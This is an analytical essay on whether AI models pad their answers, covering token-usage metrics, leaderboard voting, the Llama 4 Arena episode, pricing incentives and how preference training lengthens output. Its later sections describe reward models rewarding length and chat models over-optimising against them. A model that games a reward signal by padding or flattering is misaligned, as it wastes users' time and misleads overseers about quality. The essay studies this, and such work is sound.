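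Another vendor's data suggest that reviewers bear more of the burden. Faros AI's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that, among 22,000 developers, AI use came with a 34 per cent rise in completed tasks, a 54 per cent rise in bugs per developer and a fivefold rise in median review time.

In public projects, Kraishan found no general surge in rework within 90 days of a merge. Projects reversed 11.5 per cent of human pull requests, 6.1 per cent of those from Codex and 14.5 per cent of those from Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised. He also counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and divided that count by the size of the pull request. Claude Code did best on this measure, with 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were over nine times as long as people's, and the difference in the undivided counts was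 negligible. Padding a pull request would improve its score, because the same number of follow-up commits would be divided by more lines.

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the answer by running 88 versions of an analysis that followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects. In nearly all versions, code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. The results for Devin depended on whether the analysis treated every line as independent evidence. When it did, Devin's lines lasted less time than human lines in 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects. But removing one feature can delete thousands of lines at once. When the researchers accounted for lines in the same project changing together, only three versions still showed a difference, no more than they would expect by chance.

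So there is little sign in these projects that agents' code generally needs more rework. However, the agents were older than those in the experiments on redundancy, and code that lasts isn't always good. An unused, redundant function may survive for years because nobody has a reason to touch it.

### The case for counting

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thinks people dismiss line counts too quickly. In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* (Willison, 2026), he says a programmer working without AI might produce 50 or 60 lines of finished code on most days, and 200 on an exceptionally good one. By his account, someone who can produce a thousand a day with agents has made a real gain, "as long as the code is the same quality".

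If the code is just as well tested, as easy to maintain and no longer than the job requires, more of it means more work done. But a line count can't show whether those conditions hold. Programmers who read their own code can judge that, so the count is more useful to Willison than to a manager who uses it to compare people. He also thinks agents make it harder to keep software coherent, because a feature that takes an hour is easier to justify than one that takes a week. He adds that a single engineer can't keep track of a hundred times as much code.

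Managers who count tokens argue instead that people must try a tool before it can help them. Conaway cites a DORA survey in which about 30 per cent of developers had little or no trust in AI output, and accepts that a leaderboard can get reluctant developers to experiment. In LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026), Angie Jones, a former vice-president of engineering at the payments company Block, said that token counts helped her track early adoption. She dropped the measure once people were clearly using the tools, because token counts did not measure productivity.

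Shopify, an e-commerce company, still counts tokens but has changed how it uses the count. Orosz reports that its leaderboard, started in 2025, encouraged engineers to try AI tools, and that the company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asks the heaviest users what they are building, so anyone using tokens just for show would have to explain why. Other companies now limit spending. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cybersecurity company with a soft monthly limit of \$800 for junior staff and \$1,600 to \$4,000 for more senior people.

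## What buyers reward when they choose, and what they value in use

A company that ranks its engineers by tokens will later see the work they produce, but buyers often have to judge a product before using it. Someone in a bookshop can see a book's cover, price and thickness, but has to read it to find out whether it needed 300 pages. People choose a product mainly by what it appears to offer. Once they use it, they also notice how much time and trouble it takes.

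The argument's fourth premise is that buyers of AI systems judge by quantity when they choose. This would encourage padding only if buyers favoured extra material that they later found of little use, since buyers who continue to find longer answers useful are getting what they want.

### Thick books

In 2006 a reader asked the economist Tyler Cowen why so many padded books weren't long articles instead. Cowen replied in *Why so many long books?* (Marginal Revolution) that most people don't read the books they buy. He said they enjoy the self-image that comes with the purchase and want to feel they are getting something for their money, so publishers demand "a certain amount of heft".

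He added a second explanation, based on marketing. A campaign costs about the same for a thick book as for a thin one, so it favours books that earn more per copy. Suppose a publisher makes \$2 on each copy of a thin book and \$5 on each copy of a thick one before marketing. Spending \$1 a copy on marketing reduces these to \$1 and \$4, so the thick book goes from earning two and a half times as much per copy to four times as much. This explanation works only if buyers will pay enough extra for the thick book to make it more profitable before marketing, so it still depends on what they think they are paying for.

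In *Towards A World of Smaller Books*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Farrell (2010) estimated that about 80 per cent of the non-academic non-fiction he thought worth reading was at least twice as long as it should be. He attributed this to the economics of print and to publishers' guesses about what buyers would pay for. He expected e-books to bring many more short works, because people who would feel cheated if they paid the price of a book for a 20,000-word essay might accept one in electronic form. A commenter asked how French publishers had managed to sell short philosophy books for so long. If they can, custom probably matters as well as buyers' desire for bulk.

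Neither Cowen nor Farrell gave data on pages and sales. The nearest figures come from the publisher Flipsnack's study of 2,515 bestsellers and much-discussed books. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Bestselling Books Are Getting Longer*, their average length rose from 320 pages in 1999 to 407 in 2014. This may be the opposite of what Farrell hoped for, but he was writing about non-fiction, and many bestsellers are novels. The magazine also reports that people begin only 60 per cent of e-books, which gives Cowen some support, though that is still a majority.

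These figures don't show that length sold the books. E-books may have made long novels easier to carry, and they also hide a book's thickness from the buyer. A proper test would compare prices and sales for books of different lengths on similar subjects by similarly well-known authors. Without one, the claim that padding sells books rests on informed opinion. Even if it is true, buyers may be using the page count to judge how much they get for their money, not how hard the author worked.

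### Feature fatigue

The evidence on electronics and software is better. Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust published three studies in 2005, which AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue* summarises. In the first, people expected products with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still tended to choose the ones with the most. In the second, people built their own product from a list of features, and most chose many of them, according to CBS News. In the third, people judged products with a low, medium or high number of features before and after using them, and cared more about ease of use afterwards.

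Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), a press release from the researchers' own university, reports that 66 per cent of participants preferred the model with the most features when they judged by features alone. In a later study in which people used virtual video players, a modest majority of 56 per cent preferred a simpler model. Because the studies were separate, the figures don't show how many people changed their minds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* describes one comparison in more detail. People were more inclined to choose a player with 21 features than one with seven, but after a series of tasks, those who had used the 21-feature player were less satisfied.

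The reversal doesn't require buyers to be wrong about the product. It can happen if they only change how much weight they give to each quality. If $C$ is a product's capability, $U$ is its ease of use and $w$ is the weight on capability, its overall value is

$$V = wC + (1 - w)U$$

Suppose the seven-feature player scores 4 for capability and 6 for ease of use, and the 21-feature player scores 6 and 3. In the shop, where the weight on capability is $w = 0.7$, the players are worth 4.6 and 5.1, so people choose the one with more features. At home, where $w = 0.4$, they are worth 5.2 and 4.2, and the same people prefer the simpler one. The numbers are invented, but Thompson and colleagues found this shift in weight.

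Their model implies that if a company chooses the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers, it will include too many and may earn less from each customer over time. CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, a summary of a later article by the researchers, says that disappointed customers return products, complain to other people and buy elsewhere. It also says that Mercedes-Benz removed more than 600 electronic functions from its cars after weighing sales against ease of use. A seller who depends on repeat business therefore has a reason to limit features.

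These studies are good evidence that people can choose more than they later want, but they didn't test padding. Every feature did something an owner might need one day, like the rice answer's advice on trays and fridges. Participants also expected the extra features to make the products harder to use, so they weren't taking quantity as a sign that the whole product was well made.

The pattern may not apply to everything people buy, either. In a doctoral dissertation, *Less Is More, Until It Isn't*, Miller (2015) found that it reversed when people bought experiences instead of products. Asking a chatbot about rice is more like using a product, but chatting with one for company may be more like an experience. The press release cited Apple's iPod as a simple device that did one thing well, but smartphones that did far more later replaced it. People seem to tolerate many features if they can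 ignore the ones they don't need.

### Voting between two answers

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is the nearest thing to a public record of how people choose between AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site, created in 2023, became the standard way of comparing chatbots and came to influence the press and the industry. The site's rankings adjust for the strength of each model's opponents, since a simple count of wins would favour models that met weak ones.

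Voters fall between buyers and users. Unlike bookshop customers, they can read everything they judge, but they may only skim it. They don't pay for it, and they usually vote before finding out whether the advice works. Like annotators, they also compare two answers side by side, which may favour additions.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, where Zilinskas works. They estimated how the length, formatting and language of each answer were related to winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, had 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning, which means a 52 per cent chance instead of 50 against an otherwise evenly matched answer. The same increase in bold text was associated with 11.0 per cent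 higher odds.

That 8.3 per cent may be too low. The analysis also adjusted for the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as a text gets longer. Answers with a lower ratio won more often, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect of length. Voters may also have been right to prefer longer answers, which can be more complete, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out. Voters also favoured answers with more varied vocabulary within each stretch of 50 tokens. Padding that repeats the same words would reduce that variety, so voters may dislike it.

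Another study of compar:IA compared votes on the same text shown at different speeds. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between generating a fresh answer and, to save money, reusing a stored one. Fresh answers appeared bit by bit, typically over about four seconds, while stored ones usually appeared in a fraction of a second. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete when it appeared at once.

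One possible reason is that people value work they can watch being done. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which users of travel and dating websites valued a service more when it showed them that it was searching. But text that appears gradually may also be easier to follow, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations. Some of the penalty came from the comparison itself. Instant answers got 3.0 percentage points fewer thumbs-up than usual when the answer beside them was still being written, but only 1.4 points fewer when both were instant. Ten prompts, many of them short questions, accounted for 62 per cent of the answers in the random comparison, so the effect may differ for longer work.

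Voters do not seem to credit a model with effort simply for taking a long time. Busy servers often slowed answers down regardless of their content, and in 324,029 conversations these delays brought no detectable advantage in votes. Longer answers are therefore unlikely to gain much from the extra seconds alone, though they may gain something from being visibly written.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that people could download and run themselves. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put Meta's entry in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

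After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison also reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

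The 30-place gap doesn't measure how much voters liked length, because the two versions also differed in formatting and emoticons, and may have differed in other ways that affected the votes. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. One might expect a larger fall if length and formatting explained most of the gap, although the adjustment is based on voters' average tastes and may have missed what people liked about this model. Scores on the site were also close together, so a modest difference in score could move a model many places.

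Companies can also adapt to voters by testing several versions of a model and keeping the winner. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, found 27 versions that Meta had tested there privately before the Llama 4 release. The winner's score tends to exaggerate how good the model is, because the winner has usually been lucky. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Choosing this way also favours whatever voters like, so if they like long answers, a company could end up with a wordier model without anyone deciding to make one.

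The episode is evidence that companies tune models to win comparisons, but not that this makes the products wordier, because Meta advertised the wordy version's score and let people download a different version. Companies also didn't always add decoration to do well. In March 2025, OpenAI listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements in an update to GPT-4o, and Willison notes that the model had just reached second place.

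### Who earns from an extra token

Businesses that build on a model usually pay for each token it generates, while people who use a chatbot themselves often pay a fixed monthly fee. Suppose a token costs the provider $c$ to generate. If the customer pays $p$ per token, the provider's profit on $L$ tokens is

$$(p - c)L$$

With a fixed fee of $F$, it is

$$F - cL$$

Each extra token increases profit in the first case, as long as $p$ is greater than $c$, and reduces it in the second. So a company that sells the same model both ways has opposite incentives, unless answer length also affects how many customers it has.

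Under pay-per-token pricing, a provider could even charge more for the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that a provider could report more tokens than the model produced, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. The paper analyzes incentives and doesn't show that any company does this.

Competition limits how far a provider can go, but may not remove the incentive. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that each charge 25 per cent more than their costs. Each can run its model in a cheap mode or an expensive one, in which the model does more computation before answering. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at \$0.02. The first provider's options are as follows.

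| Mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 70% | \$0.25 | \$0.31 | \$1.09 | \$0.06 |
| Expensive | 90% | \$1.00 | \$1.25 | \$0.55 | \$0.25 |

The cheap mode is better for the user, and it gives the user and provider a larger combined gain, \$1.15 against \$0.80. But the rival's best offer would leave the user only about \$0.38 better off, so the first provider can use the expensive mode, keep the user and make four times the profit. If the rival's offer were worth \$0.60 to the user, the first provider would have to return to the cheap mode or lose the user.

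In simulations using real models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that charging for computation made the market up to 19 per cent inefficient, measured by the combined benefit to users and providers. But the extra tokens are often intermediate reasoning that customers pay for and may never see, so an incentive to sell more of them isn't necessarily an incentive to write a longer final answer.

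Fixed fees instead give providers a reason to cut padding, though perhaps not a strong one. Suppose a subscriber gets 300 answers a month, each with 200 tokens of padding, and generating a million tokens costs the provider \$5. The padding costs 30 cents a month, a small part of a \$20 fee. With 50 million such subscribers, however, the provider spends \$15 million a month on padding. Even small amounts of text are expensive at this scale. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a report that users' habit of writing "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT had cost OpenAI tens of millions of dollars.

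Business customers can discourage waste by comparing models by cost per finished task instead of price per token. A model that charges \$2 per million tokens and uses 3,000 tokens on a task costs 0.6 cents. One that charges \$3 per million but uses only 1,000 costs half as much. Some companies now set monthly limits on their engineers' AI spending, which suggests they watch the total bill.

But bills understate the cost of padding because they leave out the reader's time. A hundred unnecessary words are about 130 tokens, which cost 0.13 cents at \$10 per million. Reading them takes 25 seconds at 240 words a minute. For an employee who costs \$40 an hour, that is about 28 cents, roughly 200 times the cost of the tokens. A purchasing department could therefore choose the cheapest model per task and still leave its staff with too much to read.

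### Do longer answers keep customers?

To show that purchases encourage padding, researchers would need to find that customers pay more for needlessly long answers or stay longer with a service that provides them. No published study seems to show either. Researchers could randomly assign subscribers to get shorter or longer answers for several months, then compare how many renew. AI companies are well placed to run this experiment and may have done so privately.

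Public evidence on what users do after reading an answer is indirect. Chen and colleagues found that doubling the wait for the first answer lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22 per cent. Replies in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations showed a similar pattern. A vote between two answers wouldn't reveal this effect if both were slow. Longer answers usually take longer to generate, so they might also reduce follow-up questions, but the study can't confirm this because it compared delays for answers of similar length. Follow-up questions are also an uncertain sign of satisfaction, since someone who got a complete answer may have nothing left to ask.

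Extra length can also make a model less useful later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated users who gave their instructions a piece at a time. On five of six tasks, conversations with a model's shortest replies had 10 to 50 per cent better results than those with its longest replies to the same instructions. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. Models may also write more because they have already misunderstood the task. Either way, someone judging only the first reply wouldn't see the problem.

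*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research finding that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks. It also cites a link between chatbots that take less mental effort to use and stronger intentions to keep using them. However, intentions are weaker evidence than renewals, and short answers aren't always easier to read than long ones.

The closest evidence on continued use comes from the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested each new version of the underlying model on a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters. Average replies stayed at around 50 to 65 tokens throughout development, so Meta increased use without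 making replies much longer.

That doesn't show that users would have disliked longer replies, because the tests never varied length on its own. Meta was controlling length by removing some comparisons from its training data, so that training wouldn't favour replies for their length, and by penalising very long replies. People chatting with a character for fun may also want something different from what an office worker wants in a report.

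Version 12 of Meta's model did well in comparisons but badly in use. Meta's reward model scored it higher than its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from real users. But when people used it, the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9 per cent, and the share who engaged hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had tuned the model too closely to the reward model's scores. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, and Meta reduced them in the next ones.

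## How preference training lengthens answers

Meta had to take steps to stop training from lengthening its characters' replies. Without such steps, training can produce a wordy model even if annotators only slightly prefer longer answers. That preference can grow stronger when the reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices, and again when the chat model learns to earn high scores from the reward model.

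### What annotators choose

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two reasons. Its trainers preferred longer answers "that look more comprehensive", and training had over-optimised the model, raising its reward model score even after higher scores stopped meaning better answers. OpenAI published no figures with this explanation, which concerns how comprehensive an answer looks rather than how much effort it seems to show.

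An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), gives figures for the effect of length. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, they used only posts whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, but training on annotators' choices still made the models' summaries longer. Annotators preferred the largest model's summaries to the posters' own about 70 per cent of the time, or about 65 per cent after an adjustment for length. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over one of the same size trained only on example summaries.

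Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length, and the part that came from length wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers wanted summaries that would convey a post to someone who couldn't read it, so covering more of the post helped make a summary good. In one published example, a young man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. The model trained on annotators' choices mentions that he is nervous and plans to cycle there, which the other model leaves out. It also adds an unnecessary "Thanks!" at the end.

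Expert judges may favour length too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising American lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three standards: intermediate, good and excellent. The better document was nearly always longer. The researchers then repeated 300 comparisons, replacing the weaker document with a version that was longer than the excellent one by roughly as much as the original had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent document in 70.3 per cent of the original comparisons and 43.7 per cent of the repeats.

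If $L$ is the advantage that comes from being longer and $Q$ is the advantage that comes from everything else, the two results give

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

so $L$ is 0.133 and $Q$ is 0.070. On this reckoning, length accounted for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage. But the calculation assumes that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length, and a model that has to write more words may add useful legal analysis. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the two. One detail does suggest a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were about as likely to choose the better document when it was slightly longer as when it was more than 960 words longer. If they had been weighing the extra analysis, a bigger gap should have mattered more.

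In ordinary preference data, the bias toward longer answers is usually smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected. The bias may also be reasonable for some requests. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length counted for more in people's ratings when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial, and both kinds of request probably need fuller answers. But in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were consistently longer and tended to score lower on accuracy and harmlessness.

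### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

An annotator who can't check an answer has to decide how far to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length affects that trust. They showed 179 people questions, each with a language model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others were trivia. The researchers had chosen many questions that were difficult for the models, so the models were right only about 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

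Each answer came in one of three lengths. The models wrote the long versions without a length limit, and the median was 64 to 115 words depending on the model. For the short versions, the researchers told the models to explain the answer in as few words as possible, which took about 24 to 34 words. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The researchers also varied the stated confidence, from "not sure" to "sure", independently of length.

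People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The comparison of long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. To see whether the extra words helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where guessing would give 0.5. The data favoured no real difference between these two scores by about four to one.

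In a separate experiment with the models' usual explanations, people were already overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The extra confidence from long explanations therefore probably made their judgement of those answers worse.

The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were not annotators, and they rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. Most also lacked the knowledge to check the answers, whereas a company can hire experts or give annotators time to look things up. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be one reason models write overconvincing explanations, but they didn't test this. Still, the experiment shows how someone acting in good faith could choose the longer of two wrong answers because it seems more likely to be correct.

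### How scores come to follow length

The Bradley-Terry model is the formula that turns two reward scores into a predicted preference, and its prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. In training, the reward model's loss on each pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is therefore close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

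Imagine a reward model that can detect nothing about two answers except which is longer. It adds $d$ points to the longer one. If annotators choose the longer answer in a share $p$ of pairs, the value of $d$ that minimises the total loss is

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If annotators choose the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time, $d$ is 0.23. The reward model's scores then depend entirely on length, although the annotators' choices barely do. The model can't predict those choices any better, because length is the only useful information in its input.

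A real reward model's input includes much more than length, and the model would rely less on length if it could detect accuracy or clarity. But accuracy is harder to detect than length, and what makes an answer accurate differs from one question to the next. The less a reward model learns about quality, the more of the variation in its scores will come from simple features such as length. Reward can therefore correlate strongly with length even if annotators only slightly prefer longer answers.

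### How scores lengthen answers

The last stage of training weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's choice of answers has moved from the old one's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including the penalty. It stops the model from settling on one kind of answer too early, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

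This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the starting point for their own analysis. For each possible answer $y$, the best model's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

so training leaves every answer possible but multiplies the probability of those with higher rewards.

Suppose the starting model's answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30. The reward rises by 0.01 for each extra token and depends on nothing else, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer 30 tokens longer than another then gets a reward 0.3 higher, which multiplies its relative probability by $e^{3}$, or about 20. Applying this to all lengths gives

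$$e^{-(\ell-100)^2/1800} \times e^{0.1\ell} \;\propto\; e^{-(\ell-190)^2/1800}$$

where $\ell$ is the length. This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean has moved to

$$100 + \frac{0.01}{0.1} \times 30^2 = 190 \text{ tokens}$$

The reward in this example represents a mild preference for longer answers. If annotators compared random pairs of the starting model's answers and chose as the formula predicts, they would pick the longer one about 58 per cent of the time. Yet the trained model's average answer is longer than all but about one in 740 of the starting model's answers. The annotators never asked for answers that long and would rarely have seen one. Training applies their slight preference to every answer and keeps increasing the length until the penalty outweighs the gain.

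Developers can reduce the shift by raising $\beta$. Doubling it to 0.2 would lower the average to 145 tokens, but would also halve the pressure towards anything else the reward model rewards, such as accuracy. The example simplifies real training, which usually stops before reaching the best solution and may cap the length of answers. A real reward model may also stop rewarding extra tokens beyond some point.

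### What happened to three models in 2023

Singhal and colleagues traced the process from preference data to finished model. They took versions of Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, that had already been trained on example answers, and trained them further on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains general questions with answers that annotators compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote answers under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful, and the answers were labelled according to those instructions instead of by human choice.

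| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain independent of length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, full training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
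| Win rate over starting model, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same question, so they don't arise merely because some questions need longer answers. WebGPT's data favoured longer answers the least, but its correlation was the strongest. Its reward model was also the least accurate at predicting preferences, at 61.5 per cent against 70 for Stack and 80 for RLCD. We would expect this if reward models rely on length when they can learn little else.

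Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points, about 2 per cent of that gain, among answers of similar length. The 2 per cent figure is shaky because training had lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained both old and new ones. When the researchers tripled the penalty weight, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain independent of length rose to 15 per cent on WebGPT. It was 19 per cent on RLCD and 57 per cent on Stack, so length still explained most of the gain on two of the three datasets.

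The last row of the table comes from a more radical test. The researchers threw away the reward model and scored each answer by

$$R^* = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{T} - 1\right|$$

where $T$ is a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three datasets in turn. An answer of exactly the target length gets the top score whatever it says. Simulated judges, which were language models standing in for people, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred answers from full training.

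The published samples show that lengthening could bring improvements along with padding. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate, the WebGPT model chose paper cups and plastic cups before full training. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added seven sentences, most of them about the other options or sorting materials in general. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After training it took seven sentences, one of which named falling out of bed as a safety concern.

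### How much of the extra length was needed?

Singhal and colleagues also tried to prevent the lengthening, in part by changing the last stage of training. They raised the penalty weight, left out long answers, subtracted points for length, or rescaled the rewards to keep them from fluctuating. These changes often shortened the answers compared with ordinary training but never brought them below their starting length. Penalising or leaving out long answers often stopped the model from improving.

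On WebGPT, simulated judges liked much shorter answers almost as well as long ones. Ordinary training produced answers averaging 230 tokens. Rescaling the rewards reduced the average to 128 tokens, and the judges preferred these answers to the ordinary ones in 49 per cent of comparisons. Leaving out long answers reduced it to 127 tokens, with a win rate of 48 per cent. This suggests that many of the roughly 100 extra tokens were padding, at least for these judges. On RLCD, the answers were much shorter to begin with, and the same kinds of change lowered the win rate to between 41 and 44 per cent, so some of the added length there seems to have been useful.

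The researchers also changed the preference data. The simplest change was to balance it by length. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, for example, they discarded some of the pairs in which it was longer until the numbers matched. They did this for every length difference, so that always choosing the longer answer would be right only half the time.

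| | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation with length, original data | Correlation with length, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model that was barely better than chance. Without balancing, the model had apparently learned little from the annotators' choices besides length. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the resulting chat model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any preference training. The judges preferred them to the ordinary 257-token answers 57 per cent of the time. So preference training doesn't have to lengthen answers if the data contain something besides length that the reward model can learn.

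On RLCD, the correlation hardly fell even though the data no longer favoured longer answers. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models over several passes through the data and recorded the difference in score between each pair's preferred and rejected answers. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, which means the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. A minority of pairs were "easy", with large and consistent differences, and in these the preferred answer was usually the longer one. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer above a shorter one labelled as preferred.

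A reward model may learn to favor long answers even if the longer answer is preferred in only half of its training pairs. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 50 pairs and the shorter one in another 50. In the first 50, the longer answer wins because it answers the question while the other is evasive. In the second 50, the shorter answer wins for many different reasons, such as a correct date in one pair and a politer tone in another. The reward model can easily learn the single pattern in the first group but not the many patterns in the second. It will then give high scores to detailed answers, which tend to be long.

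That example is only a possible explanation, and removing the easy pairs didn't solve the problem. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which the reward model had been less confident, about half the data, the correlation on WebGPT fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy fell too. Adding data worked better. They paired answers at random across questions and trained the reward model to score even a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different one. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The WebGPT model trained this way averaged 139 tokens and won 49 per cent of comparisons with the 230-token version.

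### How far do these results support the argument?

The win rates depend on simulated judges, which Singhal and colleagues warn may themselves favour length. More recent judges still tend to rate longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how language models rated medical answers. An answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked about 1.3 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote each one. In simulated conversations, the difference was up to three places. Some longer answers were presumably better, but a judge with this tendency could make answers seem to improve when they had only become longer.

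The 2023 experiments partly tested whether the judges simply rewarded length. The researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each question and picked the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred them to the starting model's ordinary answers only 48 per cent of the time. The model trained on length alone wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56 per cent of the time, so the training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition and other odd padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew longer, but the win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and from 64 to 51 per cent on RLCD.

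The correlations and changes in length don't depend on the judges, but the datasets limit what these results show about human taste. Only WebGPT contains annotators' choices. Upvotes on Stack Exchange come from readers of a public website, many of whom presumably wanted a solution to a technical problem. The bias towards length was strongest in RLCD, where it came from how a model responded to instructions, so it can't be evidence that people take length as a sign of effort. These results therefore support the fifth premise, that training lengthens output, better than the fourth, that annotators judge by quantity.

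Longer answers may also be more informative, in which case a reward model that favours them is partly correct. On WebGPT, the 230-token answers had only a small advantage over much shorter ones, which is evidence against this explanation to the extent that the judges are reliable. There is less evidence of wasted length on RLCD. On Stack, balancing suggests that the extra length wasn't needed, though the random-pairing version won 58 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one at almost the same length.

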